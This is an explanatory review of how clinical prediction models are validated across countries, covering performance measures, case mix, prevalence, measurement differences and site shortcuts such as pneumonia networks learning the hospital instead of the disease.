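# Multi-country validation of clinical AI: differences between cohorts, data splits, and performance on unseen populations

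## What a claim of broad applicability asserts, and how performance is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes in facts about a patient and returns a probability. Diagnostic models estimate how likely the patient is to have a condition now, while prognostic models estimate how likely a later event is, such as death within 30 days. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, counted 4,354 papers on developing or checking such models in 2025, against 33 in 2001. Some developers train a model on patients from several countries and then describe it as broadly applicable. Multi-country validation tests that claim by measuring how well the model performs in different countries, especially those whose patients were not used to build it.

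Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, built a model that estimates the probability of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. It takes in eight yes-or-no facts about the patient and gives each a weight. The sum starts at −5.02. It rises by 0.71 if the patient is a man, by 0.67 if the leg has had no injury, by 1.15 if one calf is at least 3 cm thicker than the other, by 2.43 if a blood test (D-dimer) is abnormal, and so on. The formula 1/(1 + e^−sum) then turns the sum into a probability. A man with all four of those features and none of the others has a sum of −0.06 and a risk of 48.5%. If his blood test were normal, his sum would be −2.49 and his risk about 8%. A deep-learning model may have millions of weights and take in a scan or a heart tracing, but it also outputs a probability.

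Training sets the model's weights. Debray and colleagues used 1,295 primary care patients with known diagnoses, and the fitting procedure chose the weights that best matched predicted risks to those diagnoses. Many methods also have settings that training does not fix, such as the size of the decision trees in a random forest, which averages the output of many trees. Developers tune these settings by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on patients held out from training. They then test the model on patients used for neither training nor tuning, because a flexible model fits the accidents of its training data along with the real pattern (overfitting), and so performs better on those patients than it will on new ones. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, call this gap optimism. In machine learning, the "validation set" is usually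 the data for tuning, but in medicine "validation" means the final check, which is the sense used below.

Developers pool data from several countries mainly to get more cases, including cases of rarer subtypes (distinct forms of a disease, such as tumour types). One hospital may see a handful of cases of an uncommon disease each year and none of its rarest form, and a model can't learn patterns from patients missing from its training data. Developers also hope that a model trained on varied patients will learn patterns that hold for all of them. Debray (2013), in *A framework for developing implementing and evaluating clinical prediction models*, pooled individual patients' data from several studies, aiming for both better performance and wider generalisability. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) likewise advises developers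 to include several locations where they can. This is sensible advice for building a model, but only a test can show whether the model works on patients from somewhere else.

### Performance on ten patients

The usual performance measures are easiest to follow in a table small enough to check by hand. In this hypothetical example, ten patients come to a clinic with a swollen leg. A model estimates each patient's risk of a clot, and a later scan shows who has one.

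| Patient | Predicted risk | Clot on the scan |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes |
| B | 80% | yes |
| C | 70% | no |
| D | 50% | yes |
| E | 40% | no |
| F | 30% | yes |
| G | 20% | no |
| H | 10% | no |
| I | 5% | no |
| J | 5% | no |

Four of the ten have a clot, so the prevalence, the share of patients with the condition, is 40%.

The AUC (papers also write AUROC or c-statistic) is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Four patients with a clot and six without make 24 pairs. A and B each score higher than all six clot-free patients, which gives 12 pairs. D scores higher than five of them, all but C, and F scores higher than four. The total is 21 of 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Whether a value in between is good depends on the disease. Riley, Archer and colleagues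 (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, suggest that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 might be high where prediction is hard.

A doctor has to decide whom to treat, so someone has to choose a risk threshold. Suppose the clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk of 40% or above. The model then flags A to E, three of whom have a clot, and clears F to J, one of whom does.

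- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without it that the model clears: 4 of 6, or 67%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not: 4 of 5, or 80%.

Predictive values describe how likely a diagnosis is given the model's output, which the doctor can see, whereas sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the diagnosis, which is not yet known when the model makes its prediction. Predictive values change with prevalence, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

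Unlike these four numbers, net benefit accounts for the relative harm of a missed clot and a needless treatment. A threshold of 40% implies that the clinic would accept up to three needless treatments for every two useful ones, so a false positive cancels 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of the benefit of a true positive. The model produces 3 true positives and 2 false positives in ten patients, for a net benefit of 0.30 − 0.20 × 2/3 = 0.17. Treating everybody would score 0.40 − 0.60 × 2/3 = 0, and treating nobody would also score 0, so the model is worth using at this threshold.

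Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks in the table add up to 4.0 expected clots, and the scans showed 4, so the ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) is 1. If every risk is cut to a third of its value, the order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.875. But the highest risk falls to 30%, no patient reaches the threshold, and sensitivity drops from 75% to zero. The expected count falls to 1.3 against 4 observed, an O:E of 3. The AUC alone can't reveal this kind of fault. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They divide the risks from an ovarian cancer model by 100, after which even women at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

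Calibration can also fail when the predicted and observed totals agree. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and another 100 a risk of 50%, so it predicts 60 cases. Scans find 20 cases in the first group and 40 in the second, which also makes 60, but the predicted risk is 10 percentage points too low in the first group and 10 too high in the second. Statisticians separate errors in the total from errors in the spread with a regression on log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The calibration intercept is the constant that, added to every patient's log odds, makes the expected total match the observed one. Its ideal value is 0, which is also its value here. The calibration slope is the factor by which the predicted log odds must be stretched or shrunk to fit the outcomes, and its ideal value is 1. The predicted log odds run from −2.20 to 0, a width of 2.20, while the observed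 log odds run from −1.39 to −0.41, a width of 0.98. The slope is therefore 0.98/2.20, or about 0.45, which means the predictions are far too spread out, a typical sign of overfitting.

Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error instead, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients. In this example it is 0.10. Riley and colleagues want all the calibration figures reported together, next to a plot of observed against predicted risk, because a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

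### Internal and external validation

All of these measures describe a model's performance on a particular cohort, a group of patients collected at one place or by one study under one set of rules. The same model can perform differently on another cohort, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing where the test patients came from.

In internal validation, the test patients come from the same cohorts that supplied the training data. Developers may set some patients aside at random, or use a resampling scheme that uses every patient for testing in turn. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) complain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that researchers often call two random halves of a dataset "independent" when both come from the same source. External validation tests a fixed model, applied exactly as its developers specified it, on a cohort that played no part in its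 development. If researchers refit the model to the new patients, they are no longer testing the original.

Internal and external validation differ in where the data came from. Justice, Covinsky and Berlin drew a second distinction in 1999, based on how similar the patients are. A model is reproducible if it performs well on new patients from the same population, and transportable if it performs well on patients from a different but related one. Internal validation can test only reproducibility, and external validation often doesn't test transportability either.

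Debray and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether a validation tests transportability or only reproducibility. They tested their clot model on three other cohorts, and for each they fitted a second model to predict, from a patient's characteristics and diagnosis, whether that patient belonged to the training cohort or the new one. If the second model's AUC is close to 0.5, the two cohorts have nearly the same case mix (the distribution of patient characteristics and disease severity), and good performance by the clot model on the new cohort shows little beyond reproducibility. The AUC was 0.56 for the first cohort and 0.71 and 0.68 for the other two, which were different enough to test transportability. The 0.68 cohort came from secondary care, where one would expect different patients, but the 0.71 cohort came from primary care, like the training patients. The care setting was therefore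 a poor guide to how much the patients differed. A national border could well be a poor guide too, either overstating or understating the difference.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, object to calling any model "validated" without naming its target population, the patients on whom doctors mean to use it. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates the risk of a heart attack in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Researchers developed it on data from a Manchester hospital and tested it in other Manchester hospitals. Those are the right tests if doctors will use the model in Manchester. A London hospital would need another test there, and a roll-out across Britain would need tests in many hospitals. Researchers later studied the model in Australia and New Zealand, and their results would be very valuable to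 a hospital there but of little use to one in Britain.

For a model trained in several countries, "works on unseen patients" can stand for four different claims.

The mildest claim of broad applicability is that a model works on new patients at the same hospitals. Careful internal validation can support this, and Sperrin and colleagues consider such validation sufficient when the training data are large and already represent the target population. But doctors always use a model on patients who come after the ones it was tested on, so a hospital planning to adopt it also wants temporal validation, a test on its own later patients.

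A developer may instead mean that the model will work at new hospitals in the same countries. This has to be tested at hospitals that contributed no patients to the training data, because a random split puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test sets. Preferably there should be many such hospitals, since a buyer at another hospital needs to know how much performance varies as well as the average. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) classifies this as geographical validation, together with tests in other countries. The two need to be separated here because hospitals in one country tend to share a health system, so good performance at all of them doesn't show how the model would perform abroad.

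Most readers will take "broadly applicable" to mean the third claim, that a model works in new countries. To support it, researchers have to keep whole countries out of training, tuning and model selection, and then test on them. Training on data from many countries is not enough, and neither is a literature that covers many countries one at a time. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, a 2026 review of eye screening in children, includes studies from ten countries, among them India and Argentina. Most of the studies were confined to one programme, centre or country, and the reviewers warn that the "geographic diversity should not be interpreted as evidence of transportability". Good performance in a held-out country is much better evidence, but it does not guarantee that the model will work in another.

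The last claim concerns forms of a disease that were absent from training, which may appear even at a hospital that supplied half the training data. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) gives a formal definition, using everyday images. Each broad category contains several subtypes. The model is trained on some subtypes of every category and tested on the rest, and it has to get only the category right. In the paper's toy example, a model learns "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and is then tested on a ship. The clinical counterpart would be a model that sorts tumours into benign and malignant and is tested on a malignant type that was absent from training. The correct answer, "malignant", is still one the model can give. *Hierarchical Classification via Cascading Feature Elimination* (2026), on recognising the facial features that go with genetic disorders,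 includes a test of this kind, with separate scores for seven disorders from the training data and ten that were not in it. A test in a new country provides no such evidence if the patients there have only forms of the disease that were in the training data.

These claims can also be combined. Alpers and Westphal ask researchers to write down, before splitting any data, how the test patients must differ from the training patients. Using a stroke trial that recruited in 36 countries, they describe test patients from the following year, from a new country, and from a new country in the following year. Each case requires a different split of the same data. Few papers are this explicit. Among 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to report an external validation, Alpers and Westphal found that 17 only proposed one for the future and another 23 attempted one but described its aim vaguely.

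## How patients, measurements and care differ between countries, and what that does to performance

When a hospital in another country adopts a model, the formula stays the same, but the patients differ, and staff may measure, diagnose and treat them differently. Performance usually drops, though seldom on every measure. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) describes three things that can vary between cohorts: the spread of patient characteristics, the baseline risk, and the strength of the link between each predictor and the outcome. Differences in equipment, definitions and clinical habits reduce performance through one or more of these.

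### Prevalence

The share of patients with the outcome can vary widely, even between tests of the same model. The review *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* covers 112 tests of three American heart-risk scores on people from North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. In the median test, 4.4% of participants had a cardiovascular event, and the share ranged from 0.5% to 29.4% across tests.

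Suppose doctors use a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in two countries, and that 13.1% of tested patients have the disease in one country and 57.8% in the other.

| Per 1,000 patients | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 131 | 578 |
| Of these, flagged | 105 | 462 |
| Patients without the disease | 869 | 422 |
| Of these, flagged | 174 | 84 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 85% |
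| Negative predictive value | 96% | 74% |

The model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both countries. In country 1, however, most flagged patients are healthy. In country 2, most flagged patients have the disease, but so do one in four of those not flagged.

Some machine-learning papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity and so also rises with prevalence. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) trained models on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf. One model, a random forest, predicted whether a child would have surgery. In Regensburg 38.4% of the children did, compared with 80.5% in Düsseldorf. The model's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.85,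 while its AUPR rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Random guessing would have scored an AUPR of 0.38 in Regensburg and 0.81 in Düsseldorf, so the rise is not evidence that the model generalised well.

A change in prevalence also makes the predicted risks inaccurate. Suppose a developer trained the model in country 1, and the disease produces the same findings in both countries. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease are the odds in the tested population multiplied by a factor that depends only on the findings. The population odds are 0.131/0.869 = 0.151 in country 1 and 0.578/0.422 = 1.370 in country 2, which is 9.1 times as high. A patient with the same findings therefore has 9.1 times the odds of disease in country 2. If the model gives someone a risk of 20%, or odds of 0.25, the correct odds in country 2 are 2.27, a risk of 69%.

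Multiplying the odds by 9.1 adds 2.21 to the log odds. Because the addition is the same for every patient, their ranking and the AUC don't change, and the calibration slope stays at 1. Only the intercept is wrong, by 2.21. The correction would be smaller if country 2 had more disease partly because its patients were older and the model used age as a predictor, since the model would already predict some of the extra cases.

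In real tests, models often still rank patients fairly well but overestimate their risk. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026), a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy had an AUC of 0.708 in development and 0.718 in a second cohort where the complication was rarer. The calibration slope was 1.13, but the intercept was −1.04, so a predicted risk of 50% should have been about 26%. The second cohort had only 100 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC was 0.58 to 0.83, so the evidence that the ranking held up is much weaker than the evidence that the risks were too high. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* (2024) tested hypertension models on 17,852 participants in Norway's HUNT study. The American Framingham model reached an AUC of 0.79 and a Chinese model 0.77, and both overestimated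 the risk.

### Case mix

Countries can also differ in how much their patients vary. In a second hypothetical example, a model predicts a disease from age alone, with log odds of 0.1 × (age − 60). It gives a 60-year-old a risk of 50% and a 70-year-old 73%. In each of two countries, half of the patients have the disease, and the ages of ill and healthy patients follow normal distributions. Country 1 tests adults of all ages, and country 2 tests a narrower age range.

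| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age of ill patients | 67.2 | 61.8 |
| Mean age of healthy patients | 52.8 | 58.2 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 12 | 6 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The AUC is the probability that a random ill patient is older than a random healthy one. In country 1, ill patients are on average 14.4 years older than healthy ones, and the difference within a random pair has a standard deviation of √2 × 12 = 17.0 years. The average difference is therefore 0.85 standard deviations above zero, which gives an AUC of 0.80. In country 2, the average difference is 3.6 years and the standard deviation is 8.5 years, so the average is 0.42 standard deviations above zero and the AUC is 0.66.

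The model's predictions are correct in both countries. The ratio of the two normal curves at any age gives exactly the odds that the model predicts, so 73% of the 70-year-olds have the disease in each country. But the patients in country 2 are closer in age, which makes them harder to rank by risk. At a threshold of 50%, sensitivity and specificity both fall from 73% to 62%. The two can therefore change between populations, although textbooks often treat them as fixed properties of a test. They stayed the same in the prevalence example only because ill patients had the same findings in both countries, and so did healthy patients.

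Case mix varies a good deal between centres. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in 7 countries. At oncology centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Among the nine largest centres, mean age ranged from 43 to 56 years and median tumour diameter from 49 to 70 mm. Every model had a higher AUC at the oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95, depending on the model) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93). The mix of patients could well explain this, but staff at specialist centres may also examine tumours differently, and the AUCs alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

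### Separating a change in patients from a fault in the model

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) uses a benchmark called the model-based c-statistic, which is the AUC to expect in the new cohort if the model's predicted risks were exactly right there. To calculate it, researchers run the model on the new patients and simulate a diagnosis for each one from the predicted risk, instead of using the real diagnoses. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% therefore gets the disease in about 30% of the simulations. The benchmark is the average AUC over at least 100 simulations.

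For the ten patients with swollen legs in the previous section, the benchmark is about 0.88, almost the same as the observed AUC of 0.875. If the clinic saw only patients C to H, because other doctors had already dealt with the obvious cases and non-cases, the benchmark would be about 0.78. Any drop from the development AUC to the benchmark comes from case mix, and any further drop to the observed AUC comes from the model itself.

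Comparing the AUC with the benchmark can reveal a failure that the AUC alone would miss. Nieboer and colleagues built a model for death within six months of a brain injury on data from one international trial, where its AUC was 0.71, and tested it in 14 other studies. In one, HIT II, the AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.69. But the predicted log odds there were spread 38% more widely, which should have made patients easier to rank, and the benchmark was 0.77, so the model had become much worse at ranking them. In another study, SLIN, the AUC of 0.68 was close to the benchmark of 0.69, so a slightly more uniform group of patients explains most of the drop.

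In *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models* (2022), the largest use of this benchmark so far, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues ran 158 tests of 104 published models on patients from clinical trials. The median AUC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in the trials, and the median benchmark was 0.68. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the drop to case mix. Subtracting the medians would give two thirds (0.08 of 0.12), but the medians don't cover the same tests, because the developers of many models never published an AUC. Van Calster and colleagues cite the same study but attribute only a third of the drop to case mix. They treat 0.68 as the models' performance after adjustment for patient characteristics, but it is the performance that correct models would have had on those patients.

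Case mix probably matters more in these tests than in ordinary care, since trials admit a narrower range of patients. The share of the performance drop it explained also depended on the disease. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 against a benchmark of 0.71, so case mix accounted for most of the drop.

The median calibration slope was 0.64. If only the case mix had changed, a correctly specified model would have kept a slope of 1. Gulati and colleagues had clinical experts judge how closely each trial's patients resembled the model's training patients, and the median slope was 0.77 for the close matches and 0.59 for the rest. In 120 of the 132 tests where they could check calibration, using the model was worse than treating everyone or treating no one at some threshold between half and twice the average risk.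 At a threshold equal to the average risk, it was worse in only 10. A badly calibrated model can still help doctors when the typical patient's risk is near the treatment threshold, but it is risky to use for picking out a few patients at very high or very low risk.

Debray and colleagues used a membership model, which tries to tell new patients from training patients, to measure how different the two groups are. But two cohorts that look alike by this test can still differ in ways that matter. In the cohort with a membership AUC of only 0.56, 16% of patients had clots, against 22% in the training data. The clot model's average log odds were almost the same in the two cohorts (−1.72 and −1.75), so it would predict about 22 clots per 100 patients where doctors found 16. A high membership AUC doesn't mean that a model will fail, either. Debray and colleagues judged the clot model's performance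 adequate in all three cohorts, including the two that were easy to tell apart from the training data. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, use each patient's probability of belonging to one cohort or the other to even out the case mix before they compare AUCs.

### The link between predictors and outcome

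A predictor's effect can also differ between countries. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) point out in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* that the effect of a blood marker may depend on the stage of the disease or on treatment. Developers often miss such interactions, and the model then uses an average weight that suits the mix of stages and treatments in its training data. That average is wrong in countries where most patients arrive at a late stage.

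If a model gives a predictor the wrong weight for a new country, it ranks some patients in the wrong order, which lowers the AUC. The calibration slope usually moves away from 1 as well. Shifting the intercept fixes neither problem, and collecting more patients from the original countries only makes the estimate of the wrong weight more precise.

Differences in weights between cohorts are hard to distinguish from chance. Debray and colleagues refitted their clot formula in each of the three other cohorts. The weight for an abnormal D-dimer test was 2.43 in the training data and 3.95, 2.40 and 2.96 elsewhere. The standard error of the 3.95 was 1.01, so chance could explain the gap. The weight for cancer ranged from −0.07 to 0.68, with standard errors of up to 0.43. In one cohort nobody took oral contraceptives, so refitting gave them a meaningless weight of −7.02, with a standard error of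 58.62. A cohort of a thousand patients can show that a model's overall slope is off without showing which predictor is responsible.

### Measurement

Countries often measure the same thing in different ways. EPIC, a study of diet and cancer with more than half a million participants in ten European countries, had no standard procedure for recording diet or body measurements, and its questionnaires differed by country (Debray, Collins and colleagues, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, 2023). Even the answer to a yes-or-no question can be recorded inconsistently. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, in which 40 clinicians recorded whether each woman used hormonal therapy. The share of patients recorded as using it ranged from none to about 20%, depending on the clinician. In a later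 survey, the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

One might expect a hospital with better equipment than the developers had to get better results. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, tested this in a simulation. They generated 2,000 patients for development and 2,000 for validation, with an outcome that depended on a single predictor, and added more random error to the predictor in one group than in the other. They repeated this 10,000 times for each scenario. These are the results when only the precision changed:

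| Measurement at the new site | AUC in development | AUC at the new site | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally precise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Less precise | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 |

Less precise measurement worsened both ranking and calibration. More precise measurement improved ranking but left the predicted risks far too close to the average, with a calibration slope of 3.11.

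This happens because random error in a predictor weakens its measured association with the outcome. In the simulation, one standard deviation of the true value added 1.39 to the log odds. If the developers' instrument adds as much random variation as there is between patients, the best-fitting weight for its readings is only about 0.6. When a hospital with an exact instrument uses this model, it predicts a 77% risk for a patient two standard deviations above the average, whose true risk is 94%, and a 23% risk for a patient two standard deviations below, whose true risk is 6%. If doctors there rule out the disease below 10%, they will send the second patient for tests that an accurate prediction would have avoided.

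If an instrument always reads a little high, a model can overestimate everyone's risk while its AUC hardly changes, as Luijken and colleagues found when they added a constant to every reading at the new site. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) found the same for models that predict when an event will happen, in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*. In their simulations, random error lowered the AUC from 0.74 to as low as 0.58, while a constant shift mainly affected the total number of predicted events. Their practical example is a diabetes model validated on measured height and weight but intended for a clinic that would ask patients to report their own.

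Developers should therefore measure predictors the way clinics will, even if a stricter protocol is available. Validation results from clinical trials also call for caution, because careful measurement can produce a higher AUC than the model will reach in ordinary care.

### What counts as a case, and who gets tested

A model can also lose performance because the new hospital defines the outcome differently. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of delirium, an acute state of confusion. Some teams used a bedside test, others read the patients' charts afterwards, and some checked more than once a day. Frequent checks catch more cases, so a model developed at a hospital that rarely checks will seem to underestimate the risk at one that checks often.

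When doctors disagree about individual patients' diagnoses, a model's AUC falls. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52. The same predictions could score noticeably worse against one radiologist's diagnoses than against another's.

For the appendicitis models, Marcinkevičs and colleagues took the diagnosis from the removed tissue if a child had surgery. They counted the other children as having had appendicitis if a symptom score was at least 4 and the appendix was at least 6 mm wide. The score and the width were also inputs to the model, so it could do well on children who had no surgery by learning the labelling rule. These children made up 62% of the patients in Regensburg but only 20% in Düsseldorf, which may explain part of the fall in the random forest's AUC for diagnosis, from 0.96 to 0.85.

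Doctors also decide whom to test. The Wells score, an older rule for deep vein thrombosis, was developed in hospital outpatients, where 3% of the low-risk group had a clot. When Oudega and colleagues tested the score in primary care, the figure was 12%. Riley and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in which patients doctors suspect of having a clot. A family doctor who relied on the score to rule out thrombosis would miss about one clot for every eight patients sent home. Screening programmes can cause similar problems because they find disease earlier, which changes both the baseline risk and the range of severity.

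Differences in treatment matter most for prognostic models. EuroSCORE, for example, predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite figures for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because surgeons were taking on riskier patients. The ratio of observed to expected deaths halved, from 0.73 to 0.37, yet the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. This was a change over time, but two countries with different standards of surgery could differ in the same way in the same year.

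### Differences within one country

All of these differences can also occur within one country. In the two German cohorts, 57.2% of the children in Regensburg had appendicitis, compared with 76.2% in Düsseldorf. The appendix was visible on ultrasound in 64.5% of the Regensburg children and 24.3% of the Düsseldorf children. In the ovarian study, age and tumour size differed even among the Italian oncology centres. Riley and colleagues found that the AUC of QRISK2, a heart-risk score, varied across 364 British general practices by considerably more than chance would explain.

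"Country" is therefore a rough label for many differences, some national (such as a screening programme or a treatment guideline) and others local to a hospital. When a study has only one hospital in each country, researchers can't tell the two kinds apart, and a poor result abroad may reflect the hospital as much as the country. With several hospitals in each country, they can compare the variation within countries with the variation between them.

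## When a model learns the country or hospital instead of the disease

Differences between cohorts usually lower a model's performance in a new country, but they can raise its score during development on pooled data. If a disease is more common in one cohort than in another, anything that identifies the cohort also predicts the disease. This could be the contrast of a particular scanner in an X-ray, the shade of the stain in a tissue slide, or a health-record code that only one country's hospitals use. A model that relies on such a signal instead of signs of disease has learned a site shortcut.

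### Pooled and within-country AUC

Suppose country A contributes 500 patients, of whom 10% are ill, and country B contributes 500, of whom 50% are ill. A score gives every patient from A a 1 and every patient from B a 2. Within either country, every ill patient ties with every healthy patient, and a tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC is 0.5. The pooled data contain 300 ill and 700 healthy patients, which makes 210,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient.

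| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Order | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 250 × 450 = 112,500 | right | 112,500 |
| A | A | 50 × 450 = 22,500 | tie | 11,250 |
| B | B | 250 × 250 = 62,500 | tie | 31,250 |
| A | B | 50 × 250 = 12,500 | wrong | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 155,000/210,000, or 0.74. Everything above 0.5 comes from pairs with one patient from each country, which make up 60% of all pairs. The model doesn't help a doctor in country B, because it gives all of her patients the same score.

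Now suppose the model also recognises the disease modestly well, with an AUC of 0.65 in each country, but still ranks everyone from B above everyone from A. The pooled AUC rises to 0.80, so someone who sees only that figure would think the model is much better than it is in either country.

### Chest X-rays and hip fractures

Work on pneumonia made the problem widely known. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from both sources together, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Ranking the pooled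 patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Based on the published figures, about three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test contained one patient from Mount Sinai and one from NIH. Sorting by hospital alone puts about 98% of those pairs in the right order, and the network did about equally well on them. Most of its pooled score could therefore have come from recognising the hospital. A network trained to identify the source of an image was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but many other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

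Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital. They drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients, 10,000 NIH patients and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and trained a network on each cohort. They tested every network on new patients from Mount Sinai and NIH and on patients from Indiana University's hospitals, which had supplied no training data.

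| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the two AUCs agreed. The more unequal the prevalence, the further the first AUC rose above the second. The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana results (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the original data, without engineered prevalence, the network trained on both sources did better in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on either source alone (0.725 and 0.756). Pooling the training data may well have helped, even though the pooled test result of 0.931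 greatly overestimated performance in Indiana.

Shortcuts can also arise inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Badgeley, Zech and colleagues followed this up in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), using 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system. Their fracture model had an AUC of 0.78. They then compared the same 207 test images with a fracture against fracture-free images from patients who resembled the fracture patients more and more closely.

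| Fracture-free images matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital factors, such as scanner, department and urgency of the order | 0.52 |

The confidence interval for the last figure was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance once the two groups were alike. It could identify perfectly which scanner model took each image (AUC 1.00). Hospital factors alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve the prediction.

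Networks may still be able to detect fractures themselves. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching for a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. The Adelaide model was trained on about twice as many images as the Mount Sinai model, with fractures in 12% of them rather than 3%. It also cropped each image to the hip joint, which removes the edges where hospital markers tend to be. However, the Adelaide data included fewer patient and hospital factors, so the matching was a weaker test.

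### Recent studies

Larger networks can still learn the hospital instead of the disease. Pathologists now often use foundation models, large networks that have already learned general features from many tissue images. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the output of six such models for four diagnostic tasks in skin, breast and lung cancer. Each task used slides from two centres. They varied how closely diagnosis and centre were linked in the training slides, from no relation to a complete match, and always tested on slides where the two were unrelated. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, although two models that had learned from both images and text lost little accuracy on breast cancer. Balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity), averaged over all four tasks and all strengths of the link, ranged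 from 85% for the best combination of model and classifier to 65% for the worst.

A similar pattern appears in lung cancer slides. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, the training data included only one of two tumour types from a given hospital. On slides from that hospital, the models made almost no errors on the included type but more errors on the other. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a model trained on data where device and disease were linked did well only if the test data had the same link, while a model trained without the link was stable.

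*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) studied recordings from 590 speakers of English, Mandarin and Italian in five cohorts. The share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% to 52% across cohorts. Counting pairs as in the example above, a score based only on the cohort would have an AUC of 0.697. The paper's models, which used six different ways of turning speech into numbers, reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73 when every cohort supplied both training and test speakers. When trained on four cohorts and tested on the fifth, they scored 0.43 to 0.48, no better than guessing.

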